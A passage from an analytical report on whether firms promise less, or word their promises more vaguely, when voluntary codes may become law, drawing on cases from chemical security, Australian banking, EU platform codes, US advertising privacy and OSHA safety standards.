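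The association still requires members to follow its code, but does not appear to have tightened it to replace the law. The American Chemistry Council says the code was last updated in 2021, two years before the law lapsed. That update put more emphasis on computer security and reduced the number of practices from 13 to ten.

One requirement had become looser while federal inspectors were at work. The 2002 code required third-party verification at any site where an attack could harm people outside it. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code* (2024), which summarizes the current version, lets companies verify their systems through "testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means". The requirement may have loosened less than it seems. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes that the association has required every participant in Responsible Care to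 get independent certification since 2005. Under the newer wording, companies must also check that their security works, not just that they installed it. But an auditor hired by the company is a weaker check than an inspector who can order changes.

After the law lapsed, the industry lobbied to get it back, which suggests that the code's main purpose was no longer to keep a federal law away. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024) reports a survey of 79 member companies, 96% of which wanted Congress to restore the programme. Most said they had no adequate substitute for the watchlist checks, and 92% said federal inspections had helped them plan their security. More than half opposed separate state programmes. These companies had already paid to comply, so the survey is weak evidence of whether they would have welcomed the law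 in 2002.

The companies also expected to consider changing their security spending and measures if the lapse continued. The association published this to persuade Congress, so it had a reason to make the danger sound serious. Its members reported spending more than $2 billion on security in 2023, but the law was in force for over half of that year.

Senator Rand Paul, who opposed renewal, expected no change. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* quotes him asking whether companies would "run out and tear down their fence". He also argued that national rules favour big companies and keep small ones out of the market, although associations representing both had asked for renewal. He may be right about the fences, since a company saves little by removing one, but guards, training and repairs cost money every year and are easier to cut. The GAO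 tried to examine the old inspection records but found that the agency no longer kept them in a usable form. The agency has not assessed how the lapse affected security at the plants.

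## Do firms pledge less when a pledge is about to bind? Banks and online platforms

When the American chemical association wrote its security code, it could only guess whether lawmakers would borrow from it. Australia's banks and the largest online platforms had clearer warning. After they had made their promises, officials proposed to attach fines or audits to those promises, and both groups had time to revise them before that happened. If firms promise less when a pledge may bind them, these two cases should show it.

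### Fines for breaking the banking code

Customers could already enforce the Australian banking code as a contract, as *National Australia Bank v Rose* showed. They could also complain about a breach to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. But no regulator could fine a bank for breaking the code.

In February 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in banking, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, recommended that some promises in financial industry codes become enforceable code provisions, so that breaking them would break the law. The Australian Banking Association's *Enforceability of financial services industry codes* (2019), a submission to the Treasury, quotes his reasons, which were that customers could not be sure which promises a court would uphold and that the industry had not always dealt with widespread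 breaches in ways that prevented more. Hayne still wanted banks to write their own code, and rejected a suggestion that the financial regulator, ASIC, write the rules instead.

The association accepted that customers should have a statutory right to damages, but it opposed civil penalties, which are fines that a court can impose without a criminal conviction. In April 2019, it warned that these penalties would "likely reduce or eliminate the incentive for banks to participate voluntarily". The Treasury had raised the possibility of penalties of up to A$525 million per breach for some firms.

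The submission is useful evidence because it describes how the banks' promises would depend on the penalty. The association was less worried about how many promises the new law covered if customers could only claim damages, but it wanted tighter criteria for choosing those promises if breaches led to fines. It also asked whether large sanctions would require "a retreat to more precise, legalistic language". The association was lobbying against the fines, so it had a reason to exaggerate their effect on the code.

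Parliament created the new power in December 2020, with civil penalties capped at 300 penalty units per breach, or about A$67,000 at the 2021 rate. The association had asked for this kind of cap if there had to be fines. By comparison, a bank that broke its general licence duties could face a penalty of up to A$555 million. The association can also veto ASIC's designation of a provision.

The cap protects banks less than it seems to, because a bank can break the same promise many times. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA Submission 2021 Banking Code Triennial Review* (2021) records that individual banks reported between 3 and more than 8,000 breaches of the code in a single reporting period. If each of 8,000 breaches drew the maximum fine, the total would be about A$533 million. A court is unlikely to impose that much, and most of those breaches would probably concern promises that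 ASIC had not designated. Still, banks might worry about a fine for something their staff do thousands of times a year.

### The search for promises to designate

In 2021 the Australian Banking Association expected the next version of its code to be the first subject to ASIC's new power to designate provisions as enforceable. It told Mike Callaghan, who was independently reviewing the code, that ASIC should designate only a few provisions. It said each should impose a clear duty, in precise language, that no other law imposed, and that provisions that were "broad and general in nature" were not good candidates. Some of the code's more aspirational promises might need redrafting before they could be considered. The association also wrote that its practice of restating legislation in the code might have to change, because the new law put so much weight on strict enforceability.

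These remarks are better evidence of anticipation than anything in the chemical case, because the association made them while preparing to revise the code and linked particular kinds of edits to the coming legal force.

Callaghan (2021), in *Independent Review of the Banking Code of Practice 2021 Final Report*, shared some of the association's concerns. He argued that if ASIC designated many provisions, the code would become close to government regulation, and banks would have less reason to offer customers more than the law required. Consumer groups told him they had the same fear, but they still wanted ASIC to designate every reasonably specific promise that went beyond the law and gave customers material protection.

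Few promises were good candidates for designation under Callaghan's criteria. In 2019 the association had called the code's chapters on loan guarantees the best example of promises clear enough to designate. Callaghan noted that by 2021 legislation covered many of the same protections, so he doubted designation would add much. He thought the promises to small-business borrowers might be suitable, since most still had no equivalent in legislation. But his formal recommendations named only two candidates, both broad. One was clause 10, a promise to treat customers in a "fair, reasonable and ethical manner". The other was a new promise that banks would maintain proper systems for complying with the code.

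### How "fair, reasonable and ethical" left the code

Hayne had suggested designating clause 10, and consumer groups agreed. The committee that monitors compliance with the code considered the clause one of the most important. The association replied that people disagree about what is fair, reasonable or ethical, and that the banks and the committee struggled to determine the clause's limits.

Banks' licences already required them to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Callaghan told the association it could either put those words into clause 10 or keep its own words and accept that the clause was suitable for designation. He preferred the statutory words because he thought two sets of penalties for nearly the same duty would be confusing.

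The Australian Banking Association did neither at first. In its formal response to Callaghan, *2021 Independent Review of the Banking Code of Practice Final Report* (2022), it pointed out that Australia's law reform commission had proposed rewording the statute. The association wanted to wait for the government's decision, and said it would not propose any enforceable provisions "for this update".

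By November 2023 the draft code used the statutory words. ASIC, which was consulting the public on the draft, wrote that designating the clause was therefore "no longer an issue". ASIC did not propose designation in that consultation, and the pressure for it came from Hayne, Callaghan and the consumer groups.

This is the clearest instance in the banking case of legal force changing the words of a pledge, since Callaghan had presented designation as the alternative to the new wording. The association's stated reason was that the statutory phrase would be clearer for customers and staff, and an independent reviewer had also recommended the change. Consumer groups argued that a bank could act unreasonably or unethically without breaking the statute, but Callaghan expected such cases to be rare, so customers may have lost little.

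The change also suggests that the association, which had complained about broad wording, objected mainly to penalties for broad promises that went further than existing law. "Efficiently, honestly and fairly" is hardly more precise than the words it replaced, and the maximum penalty for breaking the statutory duty is thousands of times higher than for breaking a designated code provision. But banks already had to obey the statute, so repeating it in the code added little to their legal risk. A fine for unethical conduct might have added much more.

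### The promise about compliance systems

Callaghan's other candidate, a promise about compliance systems, had a similar history. In 2021 the association doubted that the code needed a separate promise on this. It suggested that any such promise require only "reasonable steps", so that a single mistake would not count as a breach. Callaghan took up the suggestion and recommended that banks promise to take all reasonable steps to have systems, processes and programmes that "support an integrated approach to compliance".

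The association rejected this in 2022, partly because other rules already required banks to have such systems and a bank might face "double penalties" for the same conduct. In January 2024 it also objected to the wording. The Australian Banking Association's *ASIC Consultation Paper 373* (2024) calls the proposed promise "vague, unclear and likely to increase uncertainty". It singles out the phrase about an integrated approach, which had come from the monitoring committee. If the association had disliked only that phrase, it could have proposed a clearer one. Its other objections suggest that it did not want the promise in any form.

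The association told ASIC that it had found no provision in the code suitable for designation. In June 2024 ASIC approved the new code without any enforceable provisions, noting that the association had not identified any "at this time" (ASIC 2024). The code took effect on 28 February 2025, more than four years after Parliament created the power to designate enforceable provisions.

### Whether the banks promised less

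The new code gave customers several new protections. It covers small businesses that have borrowed up to A$5 million, up from A$3 million, which the association expected to add about 10,000 businesses. A bank must take reasonable steps to meet a guarantor before accepting a guarantee, and must discuss other ways to repay the debt before selling the guarantor's main home. Customers who expect to miss future payments now count as in financial difficulty, so they can ask for help sooner. These promises are fairly specific, some will cost banks money, and customers can enforce them as terms of a contract.

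The association's 2023 draft also removed the duty to act with the care of a "diligent and prudent banker" from ordinary loans to individuals. An earlier version of that duty was at issue in the 2015 case about the apartment-management loan. In the code in force at the time of the draft, banks promised individuals that they would meet the duty "by complying with the law", so the association argued that deleting it would not leave those customers worse off. It kept the duty for small-business loans, which have no equivalent protection in legislation, and extended it to loans that the national credit law does not cover, such as some "buy now, pay later" products. These changes are roughly what one would expect if the association really was removing promises that duplicated the law.

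The draft dropped other promises, about privacy, complaints and credit cards, for the same reason. ASIC was not sure that these promises exactly duplicated the legislation. It observed that, over time, courts or the complaints authority had interpreted some code promises in ways that could differ from the legislation.

Consumer groups thought the banks had offered too little. According to Consumer Action's *Revision to Banking Code of Practice needs teeth to really help those*, the banks proposed to adopt 48 of Callaghan's 116 recommendations in full and another 34 in part. Consumer Action (2024) and other groups found few substantial improvements in the draft and concluded that the association's main goal had been to reduce banks' reporting duties and outside oversight. In the same submission, as summarised in Financial Rights' *ASIC Consultation Paper 373 Banking Code of Practice*, they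 warned that removing the diligent-banker promise would weaken oversight of consumer lending, where breaches were common. ASIC viewed the final version more favourably, judging that it kept the existing protections and added to them.

If the consumer groups were right about the association's goal, the deletions are weaker evidence that banks feared fines. Banks must report breaches of the code to the monitoring committee, so each deleted promise reduces that work. In 2021 the association was already complaining that banks had to report every breach, however minor. By the association's count, 1,175 pages of new legislation and guidance had also appeared since the code's 2019 update, so there was more law for the code to duplicate. The association might well have made most of the same deletions even if nobody had proposed enforceable provisions.

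The association's veto is probably the main reason the code gained promises while banks resisted penalties. In the ratchet-effect formula, a veto brings the chance that a promise becomes binding law close to zero, so a firm has no reason to weaken the promise. Banks could offer guarantors a meeting without worrying that ASIC would later attach a fine to it. The case shows that banks will refuse legal force when they can, but not what they would have promised if ASIC could have designated provisions without their consent. An independent review under way in 2026 gives consumer groups another opportunity to ask for designation.

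### Audits for the platforms

Technology companies first agreed to the EU's disinformation code in 2018, and a much longer version followed in June 2022. The 2022 version contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, on subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts, fact-checking and data for researchers. Each signatory chooses which measures to sign up to, so a search engine, for example, need not promise anything about private messages.

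On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a platform that gets a bad audit has one month to act on the auditors' recommendations and must tell the European Commission what it has done. A platform can leave measures out, but it must then show that its alternatives deal with the risks at least as well. If it refuses to take part without a valid explanation, regulators may treat this as a sign that it has broken the Act.

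The platforms offer a cleaner test than the banking code because their promises changed while the text stayed almost the same. According to *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, on the signatories' own Transparency Centre website, the signatories made only technical amendments and small changes to the preamble before requesting legal recognition in January 2025, so the platforms weren't reacting to tougher wording.

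Democracy Reporting International compared the measures that 11 services had signed in 2022 with those in the documents published on 22 January 2025. Its total of 132 measures includes four commitments that have no separate measures under them. The average service signed 76.8 measures in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%. The group campaigns for democracy, has signed the code itself and strongly criticises the cuts, but anyone can check its count against the published documents.

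The table adds up its figures for each company's services.

| Company | Services | Measures signed, 2022 | Measures signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |

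Microsoft alone made nearly half of all the cuts. The subjects also differed widely.

| Subject | Average signed, 2022 | Average signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Checking where advertisements appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
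| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running, monitoring and reporting on the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |

The 31% figure understates how much services cut their pledges, because it includes the measures in the last row, which cover running the code and reporting on it. Without them, the average falls by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. Those measures make up more than half of what the average service still promises.

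### The reasons the platforms gave

Most of the companies' explanations did not mention legal force. Microsoft withdrew LinkedIn and Bing from every fact-checking measure, saying the measures were out of proportion to the services' risks. But in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated the risk from election misinformation as high and listed outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Google said the fact-checking measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Google Search and YouTube, and that it had other tools.

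Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from all the measures on political advertising because they do not allow it. Democracy Reporting International objects that a ban also has to be enforced, and that the measures would have helped platforms agree on what counts as a political advertisement. It found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during recent Romanian elections.

TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises, but only on the condition that similar platforms did the same. This is the free-rider problem again, and one company's withdrawal could therefore lead to another's. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but reserved the right to reconsider them.

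LinkedIn came closest to saying that legal force was the problem. When it withdrew from several promises to users, it cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy", "critical thinking" and "safe design practices" were vague. Democracy Reporting International answers that the code is more specific than the Digital Services Act. Under the media-literacy commitment, for example, a platform reports how many times people saw its media-literacy tool. Those views are easy to count, but an auditor can't tell from the count how many are enough, so LinkedIn's complaint may have been fair.

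### Whether legal force caused the cuts

The timing suggests that platforms pledged less because the code's legal status was about to change. The Commission began converting the code in 2024, the platforms then reconsidered what they had signed, and their new lists of commitments appeared shortly before the change took effect. But several other things happened at about the same time that could also explain the smaller pledges.

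The 2022 version of the code is the biggest problem for this explanation. If the mere prospect of legal force makes firms promise less, the platforms should have held back then, because the preamble already stated the aim of becoming a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Yet they signed many more measures in 2022 than in 2025.

The firms may have thought that legal recognition was far off or might never come. They could also withdraw from any measure before it took effect. The simple version of the ratchet effect assumes that a firm can't withdraw its pledge. A firm that can has little reason to be cautious early, because it can pledge a lot, get credit for a few years and then drop whatever it doesn't want audited.

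The platforms may also have dropped promises they had never fully kept. In December 2024 a network of European fact-checking organisations reported that most platforms had failed to show that they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively. Leaving a promise unkept becomes riskier when an auditor has to check it. If some platforms withdrew for this reason, legal force did cause the cuts, but the platforms' behaviour changed less than their promises did.

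American politics is the main rival explanation. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programmes in the United States. A new administration was about to take office, and observers expected it to oppose European regulation of American platforms. Politics could explain why companies cut fact-checking by the largest percentage, but it is a poor explanation for the differences between companies. Meta cut the least and kept most of its fact-checking measures in Europe. Microsoft cut the most, and its advertising service even withdrew from measures on sharing good practice with other advertising companies and on providing staff and money to carry out the code.

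Another EU law explains part of the retreat from political advertising. In November 2024 Google announced that it would stop taking political advertisements in the EU, because a regulation due to apply from October 2025 defined them too broadly for Google to identify them reliably. The average still falls by 28% when political advertising is left out of the count.

Meta's services offer a small comparison because their legal exposure differs while the company and the politics are the same. WhatsApp and Messenger were, in principle, outside the scope of the Digital Services Act when they signed. They dropped 9% of their measures, compared with 14% for Facebook and 15% for Instagram. One would expect a difference in this direction if legal force mattered, but it is slight, and the two messaging services had signed only about 30 measures each, so they had fewer that they might want to drop.

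### The code on hate speech

A second EU code, on illegal hate speech, gained the same legal status at nearly the same time, and platforms did not retreat from it. In the original 2016 version, companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. The Commission brought a revised version into the Digital Services Act in January 2025. Its signatories promise to use their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of complaints from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all signed, as did X, formerly Twitter, which had left the disinformation code in 2023.

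The hate-speech code also brings annual audits, yet companies signed it in the same month they cut their promises on disinformation. So neither audits nor the political mood can have been enough on its own to make platforms withdraw.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hate-speech code covers content that is already illegal. Platforms have to act on complaints about such content anyway, so the code adds little to their duties, much as the statutory wording added little to the banks'. Most disinformation is legal, and a promise to work with fact-checkers can go well beyond what the Act would otherwise require. Another possible reason is that the central promise on hate speech includes a number and a deadline, which makes it easier to audit than a promise to support media literacy. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. The hate-speech code is also much shorter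 and has no long list of measures to choose from, so companies had less to drop.

### Legal force and broad promises

In both cases, firms objected specifically to giving broadly worded promises legal force, though the evidence for this is much better for the banks. Their association stated the principle in 2019, before anyone had proposed a final list of provisions to designate, and used it against particular proposals in 2021 and 2024. Among the platforms, only LinkedIn is known to have made the objection. Many of the measures that platforms dropped were quite specific, such as building a shared repository of fact-checks or publishing the main factors that determine which posts a service recommends. All the platforms also withdrew from a commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted their data. Vague wording can't explain those decisions, but expense might,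 or a view that the law already dealt with the subject.

Banks and TikTok also kept some promises in a form that was not legally enforceable. The Australian Banking Association publishes guidelines for its members on subjects such as domestic violence and customers in financial difficulty. Callaghan wanted banks to take these into account when judging whether they had complied with the code. The association refused, except for a protocol on closing branches that was already enforceable. It explained that some of the guidelines were "aspirational" and that it had not written them with the certainty that a contract needs. It also wanted to be able to change them quickly, without ASIC's approval. On a smaller scale, TikTok said after leaving the measures on political advertising that it would "endeavour to continue" publishing figures on how it enforces its ban.

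A customer cannot sue over a guideline, and an auditor does not check what a company only says it will try to do. These promises may still do some good, and a bank might attempt more in a guideline than it would in a binding code.

The banks kept the code itself detailed despite its legal force. In September and October 2022 their association considered replacing it with general principles, modelled on the code that New Zealand's banks use. Such principles would have suited banks that hoped to argue later that their promises required very little. The association decided to keep a detailed code that customers can enforce, and to leave its looser promises in the guidelines.

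## Are pledges worded more vaguely when law may follow? Online advertising and workplace safety

Australia's banks wanted enforceable promises to be specific, and LinkedIn complained that parts of the EU's disinformation code were too vague to audit. But a firm that expects a law might prefer vague wording, which leaves it room to argue later. American online advertising companies wrote privacy codes under the threat of legislation in 2000 and 2009, and several states have since passed laws on the same subject, so one can compare the wording at each stage. The second case is American workplace safety, where an agency turned private standards into law very quickly.

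### The advertising networks' code of 2000

In the late 1990s, companies such as DoubleClick supplied banner advertisements to thousands of unrelated websites. They placed cookies, small files that hold an identification number, on visitors' computers so they could follow a person from site to site and build a profile of what that person might buy. In November 1999, eight of these companies announced the Network Advertising Initiative, which would write a privacy code for them. *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes them as "seeking to avoid new federal privacy regulations". The threat was serious, since the FTC told Congress in May 2000 that online privacy legislation was necessary.

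The companies discussed their drafts with officials at the FTC and the Commerce Department, in negotiations that lasted a year, according to ClickZ's *Industry Reacts to FTC Online Profiling Report*. The FTC endorsed the result that July in *Online Profiling* (2000). Some promises were definite. Members would not build profiles from Social Security numbers, or from personally identifiable information about sensitive medical or financial matters or sexual behaviour. If they could not find an independent enforcement programme within six months, they would submit to audits and publish the results.

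Other promises were vague. Members would make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that websites told visitors about the tracking, and would give people "reasonable access" to their data. Vagueness may have suited the companies, but the FTC also thought that access raised practical problems that had to be considered before it could be defined. The wording may be vague only because neither side had worked out a definition.

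The FTC still asked Congress for a law, because members of the networks' code made up about 90% of the industry and only a law could bind the rest. If Congress had agreed, the law would have been vaguer than the code, since the FTC wanted it "phrased in general terms", with an agency filling in the details. Companies that followed an approved code would have counted as complying with the law, an arrangement called a safe harbour, and the FTC thought the networks' code had a good case for approval.

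Orson Swindle, a dissenting commissioner, feared that recommending a law after the industry had written a good code would give companies a reason to stop writing codes.

### A precise word with a large gap

Congress did not pass the law, and companies left the initiative. World Privacy Forum's *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007), a critical report by a privacy group, counts only two members in 2002 and 2003. The initiative also had associate members, who did not have to follow the code. In comments to the FTC, the World Privacy Forum (2011) said that by 2003 the agency's interest in privacy regulation "had evaporated". The fall in membership is what one would expect if the companies had pledged in order to prevent a law. But the internet advertising market had also crashed, and several of the eight founders had merged or closed.

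The code's biggest gap came from its precise use of "cookie". The World Privacy Forum points out that the word meant a file that met a particular technical standard. A company could comply with the code and still track people who had opted out if it stored the same identification number in the browser's cache, which holds copies of pages, or in the files used by the Flash video player. A programmer had described tracking through the cache in March 2000, months before the companies finished the code. The World Privacy Forum did not know whether any member used Flash files for tracking.

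The opt-out was equally literal. It was another cookie, which signaled the networks to leave that browser alone. In the World Privacy Forum's tests, more than half of these cookies failed to install on some common combinations of computer and browser. About 30% of people deleted their cookies, which also deleted any opt-out.

A company that wants to promise little can therefore use an exact definition that leaves out the next technology, rather than vague language. But the people who wrote the code may not have foreseen how quickly the technology would change.

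### The second code and the state laws

The FTC returned to the subject in 2007. In February 2009 one of its commissioners, Jon Leibowitz, warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked. That July a group of advertising trade associations published a new code. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which they set up, has run the code since. The table compares the two codes with two state laws.

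| Text | What counts as tracking | Sensitive data | How people refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks' code, 2000 | Using data collected over time and across web pages to predict preferences | No profiling with identifiable medical, financial or sexual information, or with Social Security numbers | Opt-out cookie |
| Trade associations' code, 2009 | Using data collected over time and across sites with different owners to predict preferences | Consent needed for financial account numbers, Social Security numbers, prescriptions and medical records | Link in or near the advertisement, or on the website |
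| California's act, 2018, as amended in 2020 | Targeting based on activity across different businesses or separately branded sites | Right to limit the use of a long list, including health, religion, sexual orientation and precise location | Link on the website, or an automatic signal from the browser |
| Virginia's act, 2021 | Almost the same as in the 2009 code | Consent needed for a similar long list | Request to the company |

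The category of sensitive data became more precise between 2000 and 2009, and in some ways narrower. The 2000 code referred to "sensitive medical data", which could mean many things, while the 2009 code referred to prescriptions and medical records, which are easy to identify. Neither code clearly stopped a company from recording that an unnamed browser had visited pages about cancer. The 2009 wording fits the idea that firms promise less when a law may follow, but counts against the idea that they become vaguer. The comparison is weak because different organisations wrote the two codes, and both did so under threat of legislation.

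The industry's definition of tracking did become law. Virginia's act covers advertising that uses a person's activities "over time and across nonaffiliated websites" to predict their preferences, a definition that closely follows the 2009 code. It also has similar exceptions for advertising based on visits to a company's own sites, advertising matched to the page a person is reading, and measuring how advertisements perform. The similarity suggests borrowing, though perhaps indirectly, since Virginia's act drew on an earlier bill in Washington State. Other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, used much the same definition.

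In 2018, California's legislators passed their privacy act within days so that a property developer would withdraw a stricter measure from the November ballot. They borrowed heavily from his text rather than turning to the industry's code. After the 2020 amendments, the law also covered tracking between separately branded sites with the same owner, which the 2009 code had left out.

State laws replaced most of the rest. In California, an identification number in a cookie counts as personal information even if no name is attached, so a company can no longer avoid the rules by leaving names out of its profiles. State laws also list many more kinds of sensitive data than either code did. California requires companies to obey opt-out signals that browsers send automatically. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused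 it of ignoring these signals, among other things.

Advertising companies had failed to agree on a similar signal with browser makers and privacy groups. The Network Advertising Initiative explained in *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C "Do Not Track" Process* why it was leaving after three years of trying to turn the phrase "do not track" into a meaningful standard. A company could take the phrase to mean collecting no data or just not showing targeted advertisements. California settled this for its residents by specifying what a company must do when it receives the signal.

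### Why clear promises were easier to punish

Advertising companies had a reason to word their pledges carefully even without a new law, because the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. The FTC must show what the company led people to believe and that this was untrue, and both are easier to show when the promise is specific.

The video advertising company ScanScout told people that they could opt out of its cookies by changing their browser settings. But it used Flash files, which those settings did not block. The FTC brought a deception case in 2011, and ScanScout settled. The FTC would have had a much harder time bringing a case against a company that had promised only to "respect your choices".

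Outsiders can also check a specific promise more easily than a vague one. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* found numerous breaches of the industry's rules, mostly of a rule requiring companies to mark targeted advertisements with a link to more information and a way to opt out. A researcher can see whether the link is there, but would struggle to show that a company had not made "reasonable efforts".

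Vague words give a firm only partial protection, because a regulator can still decide what they mean. In another 2011 case, the advertising network Chitika had offered an opt-out without saying that it would expire after ten days. The FTC argued that people would have expected it to last a reasonable period, and Chitika agreed to make future opt-outs last at least five years.

The FTC already had these powers in 2000, so the phrase "reasonable efforts" in that year's code is poor evidence that the drafters were thinking about future legislation.

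### Children's privacy

The advertising industry's Children's Advertising Review Unit had also run guidelines for advertising to children since 1974. By 1997 these covered websites that collected children's personal details. They asked companies to make reasonable efforts to get parents' permission, but few sites seem to have done much. The FTC surveyed 212 children's sites in 1998 and found that 89% collected personal information, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it.

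The FTC asked Congress for a law in June 1998, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. The act requires sites to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It defines this consent as "any reasonable effort", taking available technology into account, to make sure a parent knows and agrees. So the looseness of the industry's guidelines carried over into the statute.

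The FTC supplied the detail in a 1999 rule that listed acceptable methods, such as a signed form sent by post or fax, a credit card used in a purchase, or a call to trained staff on a free telephone number. The act also let the FTC approve industry guidelines as a safe harbour. In 2001 the Children's Advertising Review Unit became the first body to win approval. Its guidelines now had to protect children at least as well as the rule did, so companies that wanted the safe harbour could no longer interpret "reasonable" for themselves.

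Only four months passed between the FTC's request and the law, so the industry had less time to react than the advertising networks. The case therefore offers little evidence of how firms word a pledge when they expect a law. But it does show that a vague pledge can lead to a specific obligation even when lawmakers keep its wording, because they can let an agency define the terms.

### "Shall" and "should" in workplace safety

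When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it wanted rules in force quickly. For two years OSHA could adopt existing private standards without the usual public consultation, if the people affected had reached "substantial agreement" on them. Many of these standards came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves standards written by industry committees, and from the National Fire Protection Association. OSHA published its first batch in May 1971, a month after the law took effect.

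In ANSI's standards, "shall" marked a requirement and "should" marked a recommendation. A recommendation could still be specific. Under one standard, guardrails "should be installed" on scaffold platforms more than 10 feet above the ground. Employers didn't have to follow this recommendation, but anyone could check whether they had by measuring the platform's height and looking for guardrails.

Philip Harter was a lawyer who had helped lead a presidential task force on OSHA. His *In Search of OSHA* (1977) describes how the agency's editors changed many of the "shoulds" in standards to "shalls" and sometimes deleted the words that limited where a standard applied. One standard had warned workers who cut ice from ponds not to put it in their drinks, because it might be contaminated. OSHA's version banned ice in drinking water at every workplace.

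The change to "shall" reached the courts after a worker at a Utah copper smelter fell in November 1974 from a makeshift scaffold more than 10 feet up with no guardrails. An administrative judge fined the company $350, but a federal review commission overturned the decision. The Tenth Circuit upheld the commission in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (1977) because the industry had agreed on advice, and OSHA could not use the shortcut to turn that advice into a requirement.

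OSHA also lost when it kept the word "should" and argued that the rule was binding anyway. Under the rule at issue in the Third Circuit's *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978), owners of older cranes "should" modify them to meet new specifications unless this was impractical. The judges accepted that OSHA had meant to impose a duty. But of eight other conditional rules they examined in the same private standard, seven used "shall", so they concluded that the committee had understood the difference and chosen "should" deliberately. OSHA could still make the rule binding, but only after the ordinary public consultation.

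Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and OSHA tried to use the "should" rules as evidence that a hazard was recognised. The review commission ruled in 1980 that the agency could not do this while a "should" rule on the same hazard remained in force, so an unenforceable recommendation protected employers from a duty that would otherwise have applied.

OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) deleted 153 of the 194 provisions the agency had proposed to revoke. It kept the other 41 because they gave useful guidance or because other rules did not make sense without them. It also clarified that when a regulation refers to a private standard, only the mandatory parts of that standard become law. Twelve of the 58 comments on the proposal included requests to make the advisory provisions mandatory instead, and one of these came from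 an employer, Phillips Petroleum.

The committees wrote most of these standards before OSHA existed, so they can't have chosen "should" to escape its inspectors. But after the court decisions, if Congress had renewed the shortcut, any committee could easily have kept a recommendation from becoming law that way by writing "should". If committees feared adoption, we would expect later standards to use "should" more often.

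### Did committees change their wording?

*Regulatory Use of Standards* (Harter 1979), a report for the government's National Bureau of Standards, advised private committees on how to write standards that agencies could adopt. Harter cites examples from a 1978 study by the law professor Robert Hamilton of wording that would be too vague for a regulation, such as "within easy reach" and "ample room". Both phrases had been adequate in voluntary standards, which a firm could interpret sensibly or ignore. Neither these examples nor Harter's account of standards writers' complaints includes a committee that changed its wording because it expected an agency to adopt the text.

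Harter also found other reactions among standards writers. Several told him they would prefer agencies not to adopt their work, because agencies rarely updated it. A committee on mobile homes stopped meeting after the government took over its code, since its members could not justify the expense of writing mere advice. But the committee behind OSHA's rules on machine guards revised all of its original standards and wrote more than 20 others.

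The closest evidence of a change in wording comes from *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990), which draws on interviews with committee members and observation of one committee at work. The National Fire Protection Association had a standard for grain elevators, the large buildings where companies store grain. Grain dust explodes easily, and even a thin layer on the floor can turn a small explosion into a huge one. The standard required only that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations", and committee members laughed when asked what this meant.

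In December 1977 explosions at five grain facilities killed 59 people within a week. OSHA had no rule of its own on grain dust, so it cited the private standard against several companies. It lost almost every case because the standard was too vague or the relevant passage was in an appendix of advice. The committee learned from these cases that vague wording could keep a standard from being enforced.

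In July 1985, while OSHA was preparing its own rule, the committee considered requiring companies to maintain bearings according to the manufacturer's specifications. It chose the wording "shall be properly maintained" instead. One member said, "Let's see what a lawyer can do with that one!" This is good evidence that the vagueness was deliberate, but the members worried mainly about lawsuits by victims. The two largest explosions of 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each, and lawyers used the standard in almost every case. The members were protecting themselves against existing law, and OSHA had no plan to copy their text.

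When the committee did react to the threat of regulation, it made the standard stricter. In 1980 it moved several provisions from the appendix into the main text, including magnets to catch stray metal and devices that stop a conveyor when its belt slows. Some members privately admitted that they hoped to forestall OSHA. They were willing to be specific about equipment in new buildings but not about the dust.

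Cheit studied three other pairs of private and public standards, on wood stoves, gas heaters and aircraft fire safety, and found that the threat of regulation usually had little influence. Makers of gas heaters improved their standard substantially while the government considered a rule, but the aircraft committee hardly reacted. He chose organisations with good reputations and excluded trade associations, which he thought the least likely to serve the public. His cases might therefore understate how often trade associations choose vague words.

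### When firms want precise words

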